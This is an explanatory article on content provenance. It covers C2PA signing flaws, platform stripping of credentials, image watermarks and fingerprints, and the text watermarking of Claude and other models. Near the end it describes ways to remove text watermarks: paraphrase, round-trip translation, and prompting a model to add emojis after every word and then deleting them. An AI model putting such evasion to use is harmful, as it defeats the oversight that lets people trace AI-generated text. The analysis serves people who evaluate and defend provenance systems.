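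Revocation works less well when a product was faulty from the start. Normally, if a thief copies a camera's key, trusted timestamps show which pictures the camera signed before the theft, and those pictures stay valid. C2PA relies on this reasoning when it says that software can validate a manifest indefinitely, even after the certificate is revoked. In the Nikon case, genuine pictures and forgeries could both date from the first days of the service, so no cut-off date could separate them. Nikon had to revoke all the certificates or let the forgeries keep passing as valid.

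Validators can conflict for other reasons. In version 2.2 of the standard, a claim did not record which version it followed, so a validator might apply the wrong rules. Validators may also ignore malformed fields. C2PA's programme certifies validators largely on what their makers report, without examining the source code or setting security requirements. Researchers found that two tools can reach opposite conclusions about the same file, including about whether AI generated it. An editor who gets a warning from one validator could try others until the file passes.

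### Replaceable timestamps

A timestamping authority adds the time after the camera has signed:

S = camera's signature(claim)

T = authority's signature(hash of S, time)

The timestamp depends on the camera's signature, but the signature does not depend on the timestamp. Somebody can therefore replace the timestamp with a different one for the same signature, and the signature will still verify. The formal analysis found this weakness, and a test that altered the timestamp on a real picture confirmed it. The validators displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original.

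An honest authority stamps only the current time, so this trick by itself can make a signature look newer but not older. That is enough to harm Ana, whose photograph dates from 14 May 2026. An official who wants to deny the flood could circulate a copy with a September timestamp and suggest that she faked the picture over the summer. Both copies would pass, despite their different signing times. The study recommends putting timestamps in signed assertions, where replacing one would change the assertion's hash and break the signature.

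### Changes outside the hash

C2PA lets the image hash leave out ordinary metadata, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS position. In a test, the position in a photograph from this phone was changed. ProofMode Verify, another validator that has passed C2PA's programme, did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

C2PA's promise of weak file integrity covers only the hashed bytes, but a reader who sees a location beside a successful check is unlikely to realise that the location may not be covered. The exception exists so that Ana can delete her location later without breaking the credential. But the standard already lets an editing program redact a signed assertion, and Golaszewski and colleagues suggest handling such deletions with additional signatures. With either method, Ana could remove the location, but a stranger could not change it to another city undetected.

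A dishonest signer can do more with the same exception. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, October 2026) includes a picture of a lottery ticket that shows the winning numbers and has a genuine timestamp from hours before the draw. The timestamping authority had done nothing wrong. The signed record left out so much of the file that Buchanan could change the picture afterwards, and none of the validators he tried flagged it. Unlike the Pixel example, this attack requires control of the signing device.

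Buchanan proposes that C2PA specify, for each file format, exactly which parts a hash may skip, and that validators reject any file whose hash skips anything else. Banning all skipped bytes would not work because PNG files, for example, contain checksums that have to change when a program inserts the manifest.

### Credentials that expire

Some genuine, unaltered pictures fail validation. The office of Arizona's Secretary of State, which runs the state's elections, signed a picture in a C2PA pilot programme. The file passed validation in January 2025, but a year later it failed in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool and Adobe's Inspect.

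Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Trusted timestamps keep a record valid after its certificate expires, but they are optional. In C2PA's introductory example, a photographer's manifest remains "valid indefinitely". US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and lenders to keep certain financial records for 25 months, so a credential that lasts a year would expire before either period ends.

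Timestamps are the obvious remedy, although they have the weakness described above. The Pixel 10 creates timestamps on the phone so that they work offline. This again relies on trusting the device, and Buchanan doubts that the device deserves that trust, though he has not tested this feature. McCollum points out that expiry has an odd benefit, because it limits how far back someone could use validated records to profile a photographer. This protects privacy poorly, since the old record stays readable in the file and only the proof is lost.

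### Fixes and high-stakes uses

C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the study. Version 2.3 of the standard, dated 5 January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions before the study came out. Version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their remaining concerns. The researchers still want compulsory revocation checks, timestamps that nobody can swap, protection for the whole file, consistent validators and independent security audits of certified products. These are mostly changes to rules and software, and C2PA could make them without replacing the cryptography, which the researchers consider sound.

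On 11 May 2026, less than three weeks after the study appeared, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It issues certificates to two camera models, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history. The system should help with expired certificates, but it cannot make a reader's validator check whether a certificate has been revoked.

Supporters argue that imperfect evidence is better than none. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) argues that AI systems that influence insurance claims and military strikes should work from authenticated pictures. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells authentication technology, and concedes that the technology is "not a silver bullet". The argument is reasonable where a credential is one piece of evidence among several. If Nora knows Ana, has the original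 file and checks for revocation herself, a signature gives her useful extra evidence that nobody altered the picture on its way to the agency.

It is much weaker where people act on the credential alone. Suppose cameras sign a million photographs a day and ten are forgeries. A signed photograph picked at random is almost certainly genuine, but forgers concentrate on pictures that will spread or decide a case, so five of that day's 50 most shared signed photographs might be forged. Courts and newspapers mostly deal with the kinds of pictures that forgers choose. The paper's advice not to rely on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence is therefore sound if relying on it means accepting a validator's result as sufficient. Even if a version of the standard met all five goals, an editor would still need to ask Ana, or someone else who was in the street, how high the water was.

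## What happens to the record when a file is shared

Nora, at the photo agency, may have Ana's original flood photograph. Almost everyone else sees a copy that has passed through a social network or messaging app, and these services usually remove the Content Credential.

### Why uploading removes the credential

Platforms rarely store a picture exactly as it arrives. Their software decodes the file into pixels, shrinks the image to a few standard sizes and recompresses each version into a new file. The original file stores the manifest separately from the pixel data, so the new files lack it unless the software copies it across.

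Copying the manifest would not be enough. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that any recompression or format change breaks the match with the image hash, even if the picture looks the same. To keep the history intact, a platform would have to sign a new manifest for its smaller version, as the agency's program did when Nora cropped the photograph.

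A screenshot loses the record because the phone makes a new picture of whatever is on the screen instead of copying the original file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing, format changes, and uploads and downloads among the ways a file can lose its metadata. Sending a file in a private message can also remove the record. According to Goedecke, in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, a picture sent as a Facebook message and downloaded again has no manifest.

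Storing the records would also cost money. Goedecke estimates that each one takes up tens or hundreds of kilobytes. At 100 kilobytes each, the records for ten billion pictures would take up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes.

A platform can read a file's credential when it is uploaded, use it to label the post and then discard it. A post can therefore have a visible label while its file has no record, so viewers have to trust the platform about the file's origin. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that platforms also sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

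### Tests of the major platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a single video. The newspaper made it with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it on eight major platforms with the default settings. None of them kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube labelled the video at all, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open.

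In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise on the same platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. The files were easy cases because nobody had tried to hide where they came from.

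Much of the failure came from a mismatch between the signals that generators wrote and those that platforms read. IPTC compared the results for each company's files. OpenAI and Google declared the AI origin in a C2PA manifest but used different versions of the standard. Meta put the same declaration in an unsigned IPTC field.

| Made with | How the file declared its origin | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
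|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Simple C2PA record | Recognised | Recognised | Apparently not read |
| Google | More complex C2PA record | Recognised | Not recognised | Apparently not read |
| Meta | Ordinary IPTC field | Not recognised | Recognised | Sometimes recognised |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two of the three companies, which fits their scores of 67%. IPTC recommends that generators write the declaration in both places, which would help honest disclosure.

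Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that Meta's AI website did not seem to add Content Credentials to the files it made. In May 2026 the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, expressed concern at reports that only some of the output from Meta's own AI tools received proper labels.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first findings and described labelling as a work in progress. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time. Since then, TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reported in May 2026 that Instagram would soon support C2PA, and C2PA (2026) announced on 27 July that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

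TikTok says it has labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations. Nobody can turn that number into a success rate without knowing how many AI-generated items TikTok carries. Indicator's figure of one in three is a better guide to what a viewer could expect, at least in March.

### Two ways to recover a lost record

A watermark or fingerprint can lead back to a record that a platform has removed, if somebody stored a copy of the record first. Suppose the generator that made the synthetic flood picture adds a watermark for this purpose.

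1. The generator gives the picture an identification number and embeds the number in the pixels.
2. It hashes the marked picture, signs the manifest and stores a copy of the manifest in a database under that number.
3. A platform removes the manifest from the file.
4. Tom, the reader abroad, uploads the file to a checking tool, which reads the number from the pixels and fetches the manifest.
5. The tool checks the manifest's signature and compares its image hash with the file.

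How much Tom learns depends on the last step. If the platform removed the manifest and changed nothing else, the hash can still match, and the recovered record is as good as an attached one. If the platform also shrank the picture, the match fails. Tom can still use the number to work out where the picture probably came from, but he cannot tell whether the platform only shrank it or somebody changed the height of the water.

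A fingerprint needs no mark in the picture, so the agency can use one for photographs it took years ago. A simple version divides a picture into an 8 × 8 grid and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others, producing a string of 64 bits. A recompressed copy of Ana's photograph might differ from the original in two or three bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half of them. The agency stores the string with Ana's manifest. When Tom submits a copy, the tool computes its string, looks for stored strings that differ in only a few places, and returns their manifests.

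Heavy editing can remove a watermark. Someone could also copy a watermark from one picture into another, which Young and colleagues' January 2026 report for Microsoft describes as difficult but not impossible. The decoder would then read a genuine number that belongs to a different picture.

Fingerprints produce more false matches as the database grows. If two unrelated pictures have a one-in-100-million chance of matching, a search through a billion entries will return about ten false matches. A small but important edit may also leave the fingerprint unchanged. If someone made the synthetic flood picture by raising the water a metre in Ana's photograph, the tool could still match it to her manifest. A collage that uses one corner of her photograph will probably not match.

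| | Watermark with a number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Mark the picture and store the manifest | Store the fingerprint with the manifest |
| Typical loss | Editing damages the mark | Editing changes the overall look of the picture |
| Typical false result | A mark copied from another picture | A different picture that looks similar |
| Search | One exact number | All near matches, then a human check |
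| Control | Whoever runs the decoder and the database | Whoever runs the database |

Fingerprints are also harder to run at scale. Reviewers need stored thumbnails to compare, and a video may need a fingerprint for every frame and for the soundtrack. An operator that wants to switch to a better fingerprinting method may be unable to convert its old database. Young and colleagues therefore recommend using fingerprints for manual investigations, not for answering the public automatically.

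Both methods need somebody to run the database. In the arrangement that Young and colleagues analyse, the company that signed the picture runs its own. They leave open whether these databases should eventually form one central collection or a decentralised network. Until that is settled, Tom has to guess which company's tool to try. Watermarks also raise the question of who may use the decoder. If anyone can query it without limit, attackers can learn from its output, but if only the company can use it, the public has to trust the company's reports.

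### How well image watermarks survive

Google's SynthID is the most widely used image watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that one neural network slightly alters a finished picture and a second detects the alterations. The method does not depend on how the picture was made, so other companies can add it to their own generators. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images the same month.

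In Google's own tests, Gowal and colleagues compared the version that the company offers to partners with other watermarks from the research literature. They set each detector to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000. Across a range of changes to the pictures, Google's detector missed the fewest marked ones on average, and human raters found its mark the hardest to see.

Even a low error rate produces many wrong flags when a platform checks many pictures. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 have the mark, and its detector finds 95% of marked pictures and wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 1,000. It would find 9,500 marked pictures and wrongly flag 990 unmarked ones, so roughly one flag in eleven would be wrong. The platform can choose a stricter setting to reduce wrong flags, but it will then miss more marked pictures.

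Nemecek and colleagues tested a rival mark, Meta's Pixel Seal, which embeds 256 bits. On an unmarked picture, the decoder gets about half the bits right by chance. They counted a mark as present if at least three quarters of the bits were correct. They marked 500 images and put separate copies of each through compression, a 10% crop, and a simulated screenshot. All 1,500 copies passed, and in the worst one the decoder read 90% of the bits correctly.

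These results concern ordinary handling. The outlook is much worse when someone deliberately tries to remove a mark. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to defeat even the best current watermarks, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible.

Detection tools can also be unreliable. In January 2026, journalists used Google's tool to check a picture of a woman's arrest posted by the White House, and it detected a SynthID mark. The Intercept (2026) reported on that basis that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI. A few hours later, Google said it could not reproduce the result. Other evidence also suggested that the picture had been altered. The woman's attorney, who was present, said she had not been crying, and the White House called the picture a meme.

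The way the tool answers may be a cause. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini, the company's AI assistant, checks for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply. A user cannot easily tell which parts of the reply come from the watermark check and which come from the model's reasoning. OpenAI's checker avoids this problem by returning a fixed result for each signal.

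### Microsoft's case for using both signals

Young and colleagues argue for using signed metadata and watermarks together, because the metadata resists forgery and the watermarks usually survive an upload. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although the report openly discusses the standard's faults.

To test the idea, they listed what a checker might find if a company had signed a picture, watermarked it and stored its fingerprint. For example, the manifest may be intact, broken or missing, and the watermark may lead to a matching record, a non-matching one or none. Of the 60 combinations, 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed. In 16 of these, the manifest is still attached and matches the file. In the other four, the manifest is missing or does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches. The watermark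 also helps if somebody has replaced the manifest with one from another picture.

The combinations are not equally common, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable signal until C2PA is more widespread. Both routes also require the file's hash to match, so neither works for a picture that a platform has shrunk or recompressed. For such a picture, the watermark gives only what Young and colleagues class as a low-confidence result.

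Young and colleagues advise that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to investigators who know how the signals fail. If platforms follow that advice but keep recompressing pictures without signing the new versions, most viewers will see no result. The combination therefore depends on the platforms' cooperation almost as much as the manifest alone does. Young and colleagues ask platforms to preserve the editing details and to consider adding their own manifests when they change an upload.

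### Turning the signals round

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for deceptions that exploit people's trust in the signals to make genuine media look synthetic, or synthetic media look genuine.

An official who wants to dismiss Ana's photograph could open it in an AI editing program, erase one raindrop and share the result. The program would accurately record that AI changed part of the picture. If a platform shortens that record to an "AI" label, viewers may conclude that there was no flood, although nobody has forged anything. The remedy is to show viewers more of the record, especially a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed, so they can see that the edit was trivial.

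AI detectors, which look for traces of generation instead of a deliberate mark, are open to a similar trick. Someone can feed a genuine photograph into a generator to get a close imitation, then publish the detector's correct result for the imitation as proof that the original is fake.

In the opposite attack, somebody removes the marks from the synthetic flood picture and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. A validator can catch this only if somebody has noticed the theft and the validator checks for revoked certificates, which Adobe's did not do in the Nikon case.

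A shared store of manifests would help against the first kind of attack. If Ana had deposited her manifest on the day of the flood, a checker could find it and see that her photograph existed before the official's version. No such store exists yet. Young and colleagues worked through these attacks as scenarios and did not measure how often they occur.

### A credential and a watermark that disagree

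Using two signals creates a new problem when they contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and added the Pixel Seal watermark to each. They then signed two copies of every image, one with a record that listed AI as its creator and the other with a record that listed only an edit in a photo program.

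Both signatures were valid, and the watermark was intact in both copies. When the researchers uploaded an example to the public Content Credentials Verify website, it showed the first copy as AI-generated and the second as edited by a person. Its only warning for either copy was that it did not recognise the research team's certificate. The site read the metadata without checking for the watermark. A watermark detector would have found the watermark but would not have read the metadata.

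Such a contradiction can arise without dishonesty. A designer might open a watermarked AI image that has lost its manifest, adjust the colours and export it with a new credential. The credential records the edit accurately but omits the image's earlier history, because the program has no record of it.

Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both signals together and flagging any file whose valid manifest doesn't mention AI but whose watermark indicates it. This rule correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. The perfect score is weak evidence of how the rule would perform in practice, because the researchers controlled both the marking and the detection, and used one unusually robust watermark. The experiment does show that the two systems can give conflicting results unnoticed and that comparing them is technically simple.

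A disagreement between the record and the watermark is harder to interpret. Someone may have hidden the file's AI origin, or copied a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. An editor can learn from the joint check only that the file needs investigating. If an attacker has removed the watermark, the check finds no disagreement and only the false record remains.

In March 2026 Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared a file's C2PA data with its watermark. OpenAI released a public tool in May that checks an image for both. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says the tool reports the C2PA data and the SynthID watermark separately, with no overall verdict. The tool also recognises only OpenAI's own signals. Nemecek and colleagues would prefer editing programs to look for existing watermarks before signing anything, but this would require companies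 to give one another access to their detectors.

### What a missing credential implies

OpenAI's guide warns that a "not detected" result does not show that a person made the content. How much a missing signal should worry Tom depends mainly on what share of genuine pictures have one.

Very few images are signed at present. Goedecke, writing in July 2026, cites the image-analysis site FotoForensics, which finds about 600 signed images among the 900,000 it processes each year, or one in 1,500. Nearly all of those are AI-generated. People upload pictures to the site because they doubt them, so the sample is not random, but the share of signed photographs across the internet is probably also tiny. Goedecke knew of only one phone, Google's Pixel 10, that signed photographs by default.

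Suppose 1,000 pictures of the flood are circulating, of which 900 are genuine and 100 synthetic. Before checking anything, Tom would put the chance that a given picture is synthetic at 10%. Suppose also that 1% of the genuine pictures still have a credential when they reach him, and that 20% of the synthetic ones still have some mark of their origin. That leaves 891 genuine pictures and 80 synthetic ones with no signal. The chance that one of these is synthetic is

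80 / (80 + 891) ≈ 8%.

The missing credential has made the picture very slightly less suspicious, because synthetic pictures are currently more likely to have a signal. If forgers had removed the marks from all 100 synthetic pictures, the figure would be 100 in 991, or almost exactly the 10% Tom started with.

The answer changes if cameras sign by default and platforms preserve the records. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

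| Genuine pictures that keep a credential | Genuine pictures without a signal | Synthetic pictures without a signal | Chance that a picture without a signal is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 80 | 8% |
| 50% | 450 | 80 | 15% |
| 95% | 45 | 80 | 64% |

Goedecke concludes from the same reasoning that signing only AI-generated images is pointless, and that C2PA will become useful once unsigned photographs are rare. I agree where someone intends to deceive, but people can still use a mark to identify an AI image if nobody has tried to remove it. Even in the last row, 45 of the 125 pictures without a signal are genuine. Many of these would probably come from people with old cameras, or from witnesses who had removed the record to protect themselves.

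## Why text is harder to mark than images

A platform that strips the provenance record from the flood photograph could change its software to preserve that record. But when Tom copies a paragraph from the newspaper's report on the flood, he gets only a string of characters, with no obvious place for a byline, a web address or a signature.

### Signing a whole document

Publishers can sign text much as Ana's camera signs a photograph, as long as the text stays in a file. C2PA's standard already supported PDFs, and version 1.4, from November 2023, added e-books and office documents. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe pointed out at the time that a credential could identify which passages of an e-book AI had produced or edited. Under version 2.4, a news website can put the manifest, or a link to it, in the code of an article's page, and a programmer can put one in a comment in a program. Encypher,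 a company that sells signing services and says it wrote the text part of the standard, publishes free software for both methods. If a format has no room for a manifest, the publisher can keep it in a separate database.

### Invisible characters

Version 2.3 added a method for plain text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between forms of the character before them, such as the colour and black-and-white versions of an emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can write a manifest as a string of selectors, one for each byte, and add it to the end of the article. If someone copies the whole article into an email, the manifest goes with it, unless the email program filters out invisible characters.

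The manifest can be much larger than the text. Most selectors take up four bytes, so a 10-kilobyte manifest adds nearly 40 kilobytes to an article that might otherwise be five.

Quoting a signed article breaks its provenance record. If someone copies only the first paragraph, they leave behind the selectors that hold the record. If they copy only the last paragraph and the selectors after it, the hash no longer matches, because it covers all the visible text. If they paste two complete signed articles into one document, the validator finds two records and reports an error.

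C2PA intends this method only for cases where no other is feasible, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the method. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the Unicode Technical Committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They concede that it probably won't disrupt searching or the display of text, but they doubt that plain text should contain metadata at all.

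Anyone can delete the selectors, so the method suits a newspaper signing its own work better than an AI company marking its output.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A statistical watermark puts the signal in the choice of words, so copying the text preserves it. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program draws one at random. The watermark replaces the random number in that draw with one that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce.

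The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, recalls working out such a scheme at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. His program combines the key with the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. It then picks the candidate with the largest value of

r^(1/p),

where p is the probability that the model gave that candidate.

Here is a constructed example. A model has written "By noon the water had" and is considering three ways to continue.

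| Next word | Probability p | Number from the key r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| risen | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| climbed | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| surged | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.000006 |

The program writes "climbed". After different preceding words, the key would produce different numbers, and "risen" might win instead. Over many draws, "risen" wins 60% of the time, "climbed" 30% and "surged" 10%, which matches the model's probabilities. Taking logarithms shows why. The winner is the candidate with the smallest value of −ln(r)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes at an average rate of p. A bus that comes twice as often is twice as likely to arrive first, so a word with twice the probability is twice as likely to win.

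Google DeepMind published a related method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. It replaces Aaronson's formula with a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, and the key determines which one wins each match.

Another method, from 2023, uses the key to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the green ones more likely. Unlike Aaronson's rule, this changes the model's probabilities, which matters in the dispute over writing quality.

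### How a detector scores a text

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the user's prompt or the model's probabilities. For each token, it recomputes r from the key and the preceding tokens, then awards

−ln(1 − r)

points. In the example, "climbed" earns 1.6 points, while "risen" would have earned 0.7. Since each score depends only on a few neighbouring tokens, the detector can also examine a paragraph from the middle of a longer text, which defeats C2PA's hash.

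In unmarked text, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The tokens then average 1 point each, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 1. Marked text scores higher because the program favours tokens with a large r. If two options are equally likely, it picks the one with the larger r, and the average score is

1 + 1/2 = 1.5.

With four equally likely tokens, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1. If only one token is possible, the average stays at 1, and the watermark adds nothing.

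The European code of practice exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from marking, according to the United Nations University (UNU). In a hypothetical example at that length, unmarked passages average 200 points, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. If every token in a marked passage had two equally likely options, the passage would average 300 points, about 7 standard deviations above the unmarked average. Fewer than one unmarked passage in a billion would score that high.

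If only one token in five offers such a choice, the marked passage averages

40 × 1.5 + 160 × 1 = 220 points.

A marked passage like this scores only 1.4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, and about one unmarked passage in twelve would score at least as high. A detector strict enough to flag one unmarked passage in 1,000 would find about 4% of marked passages like this.

Longer marked texts are easier to identify because the extra points from the mark grow in proportion to the text's length, while the spread of scores grows only with the square root of the length. The table shows the expected score of a marked text, in standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

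| Length in tokens | Every token is a free choice | One in five | One in fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 35.4 | 7.1 | 0.7 |

A reasonable guess is that one word in five could be replaced with a similar one, though the choice between them is rarely evenly balanced. In a sample paragraph in Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), a similar word would have worked for 8 of the 55 words.

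### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from its Claude models to comply with the European Union's AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text and traces the approach to Aaronson's proposal.

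Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark works poorly on short passages, which contain few choices. Factual text can also leave little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct. If Claude only corrects the grammar and punctuation in a person's draft, the watermark can affect only the corrections, which may be too few to make it detectable. If Claude chose one token in fifty, even 5,000 tokens would not be enough, as the last column of the table illustrates.

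Computer code is a less certain case. Anthropic says code generally contains less of the watermark than prose because much of it has to be exact. Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of choice, for example in variable names and the order of operations. A reader of his blog replied that models copy the conventions of the code they are working on and that formatting tools remove many of the remaining differences, but neither of them offered measurements.

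The newest Claude models mark their text, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company is still adding watermarks to some older models. It also warns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly it chooses words.

Most people cannot check for the mark because Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can companies that have to check their own Claude output. The newspaper could ask for access, but Tom could not. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) described the same situation on 20 November. Anthropic's public tool, *Check if a file was made with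 Claude*, reads only the Content Credentials in files.

Anthropic plans to widen access to the detector, although unlimited use would help people remove the mark, as it would with image watermarks. Someone who obtained the key could write text that the detector would attribute to Claude.

### Google, OpenAI and others

OpenAI could have been first, as Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the 2022 scheme there. The company's leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they feared losing customers to a competitor that did not watermark. A legal requirement on every large company removes most of that fear. OpenAI said it would follow, though in August the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to miss the European deadline.

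Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Few people seem to have noticed, since Android Authority was still hoping in August 2026 that Gemini would adopt text watermarking. Mowshowitz calls Google's detector public, but Aaronson says Google restricts it so heavily that it has been of limited use to academics who want to check students' work.

Meta has its own watermarking method, TextSeal. In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke names TextSeal and SynthID-Text as the two popular approaches and expects every company to be watermarking by 2027. But people can run openly available models on their own computers, where nobody can make them keep a watermark switched on.

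### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement angered many writers. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool should always choose the most precise word it can. He accepts compromises for speed and cost, because these serve the user, but not for a hidden signal that serves someone else. 404 Media sided with him and quoted the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who complained that Anthropic "declares words fungible".

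Gruber is right about synonyms, but he assumes that the watermark replaces a better word with a worse one. Without the watermark, the model would still have chosen "risen" or "climbed" at random. Aaronson and Mowshowitz both make this point, and Aaronson adds that there was never an "original document" for the watermark to spoil, only many possible ones. Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* replies that the watermark acts while the model is choosing its words, so nobody alters a finished text. A user who always wants the most probable word can turn the randomness off where a product allows it, though people generally find that this makes the writing worse.

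Six Colors offers a weaker defence, that language models generate text rather than write it. Readers can still find generated text clumsy.

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two methods. Gruber describes the one with green and red lists, and his objection has some force there because that method does push a model away from words it would otherwise have chosen. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness.

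Google tested how marking affects quality by giving some Gemini users marked text and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. The ratings, from about 20 million responses, showed no statistically significant difference. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same result from its own tests but gives no figures. Ratings are a crude measure of style, since few people would give a thumbs-down over a synonym, but a test of that size would probably have detected even a small average decline.

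The evidence therefore favours the watermark's defenders, but outsiders cannot verify which SynthID-Text setting Anthropic uses. One setting preserves the quality of the text, and another lowers it somewhat to make the mark easier to detect. Anthropic's description fits the first, but the company has not published its exact configuration.

### How much editing removes the mark

Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. Much less than a full rewrite may remove it, because changing one token also changes the numbers for the tokens after it. If each number depends on the four preceding tokens, a token keeps its score only when it and those four are all unchanged. Replacing one token in twenty at random would leave about 77% of the tokens with their scores (0.95^5), and replacing one in five would leave only about 33%. The Scholarly Kitchen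 (2026), a blog about academic publishing, notes that a writer cannot know in advance how much rewriting would remove the watermark from a particular text.

Someone who wants to remove the mark can more easily translate the text into French and back, or have another model paraphrase it. They can also ask the first model to put an emoji after every word, then delete the emojis themselves. The detector then calculates each word's number from the wrong preceding tokens, because the emoji that came before the word is gone.

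Researchers are trying to attach the watermark to a text's ideas instead of its tokens, which should make paraphrasing less effective at removing it. Aaronson finds this promising but cites a theoretical result suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof. Some readers of his blog doubt one of those assumptions, that an attacker can get from one good version of a text to any other through a series of small changes.

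Mowshowitz thinks few people will bother to remove the mark. Anyone can already check a text with Pangram, a program that recognises AI writing by its style, and rewrite it until it passes as human, yet hardly anyone does. His prediction is fair for hurried students but less convincing for propagandists, who have more to gain and can automate the work.

### Involvement and authorship

Even a strong watermark shows only that a model probably chose many of the words. Anthropic states that it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Suppose Ana writes an account in Portuguese of a flood she saw, and has Claude translate it into English. The translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word, even though Ana decided what to say. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers' own releases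 could also be marked if they use Claude to tidy up or translate them.

A student, by contrast, could have Claude write a whole essay and then swap in enough synonyms to hide the mark. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* observes that such a student may contribute nothing else and still pass the test. A university that punished students based on the watermark alone could therefore penalise an honest translation and miss the essay Claude wrote.

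Quotations cause a smaller problem. If Tom quotes a marked paragraph in his own article, the quoted words keep their scores. Reece (2026) suggests that a short quotation may contain too few words to reveal a pattern. Tom's own words also dilute the signal. If he quotes 300 marked tokens in an article of 2,000, and one marked token in five was a free choice, the whole article scores only 0.7 standard deviations above normal. Mowshowitz, who often quotes AI output, expects his own posts to contain some of the watermark.

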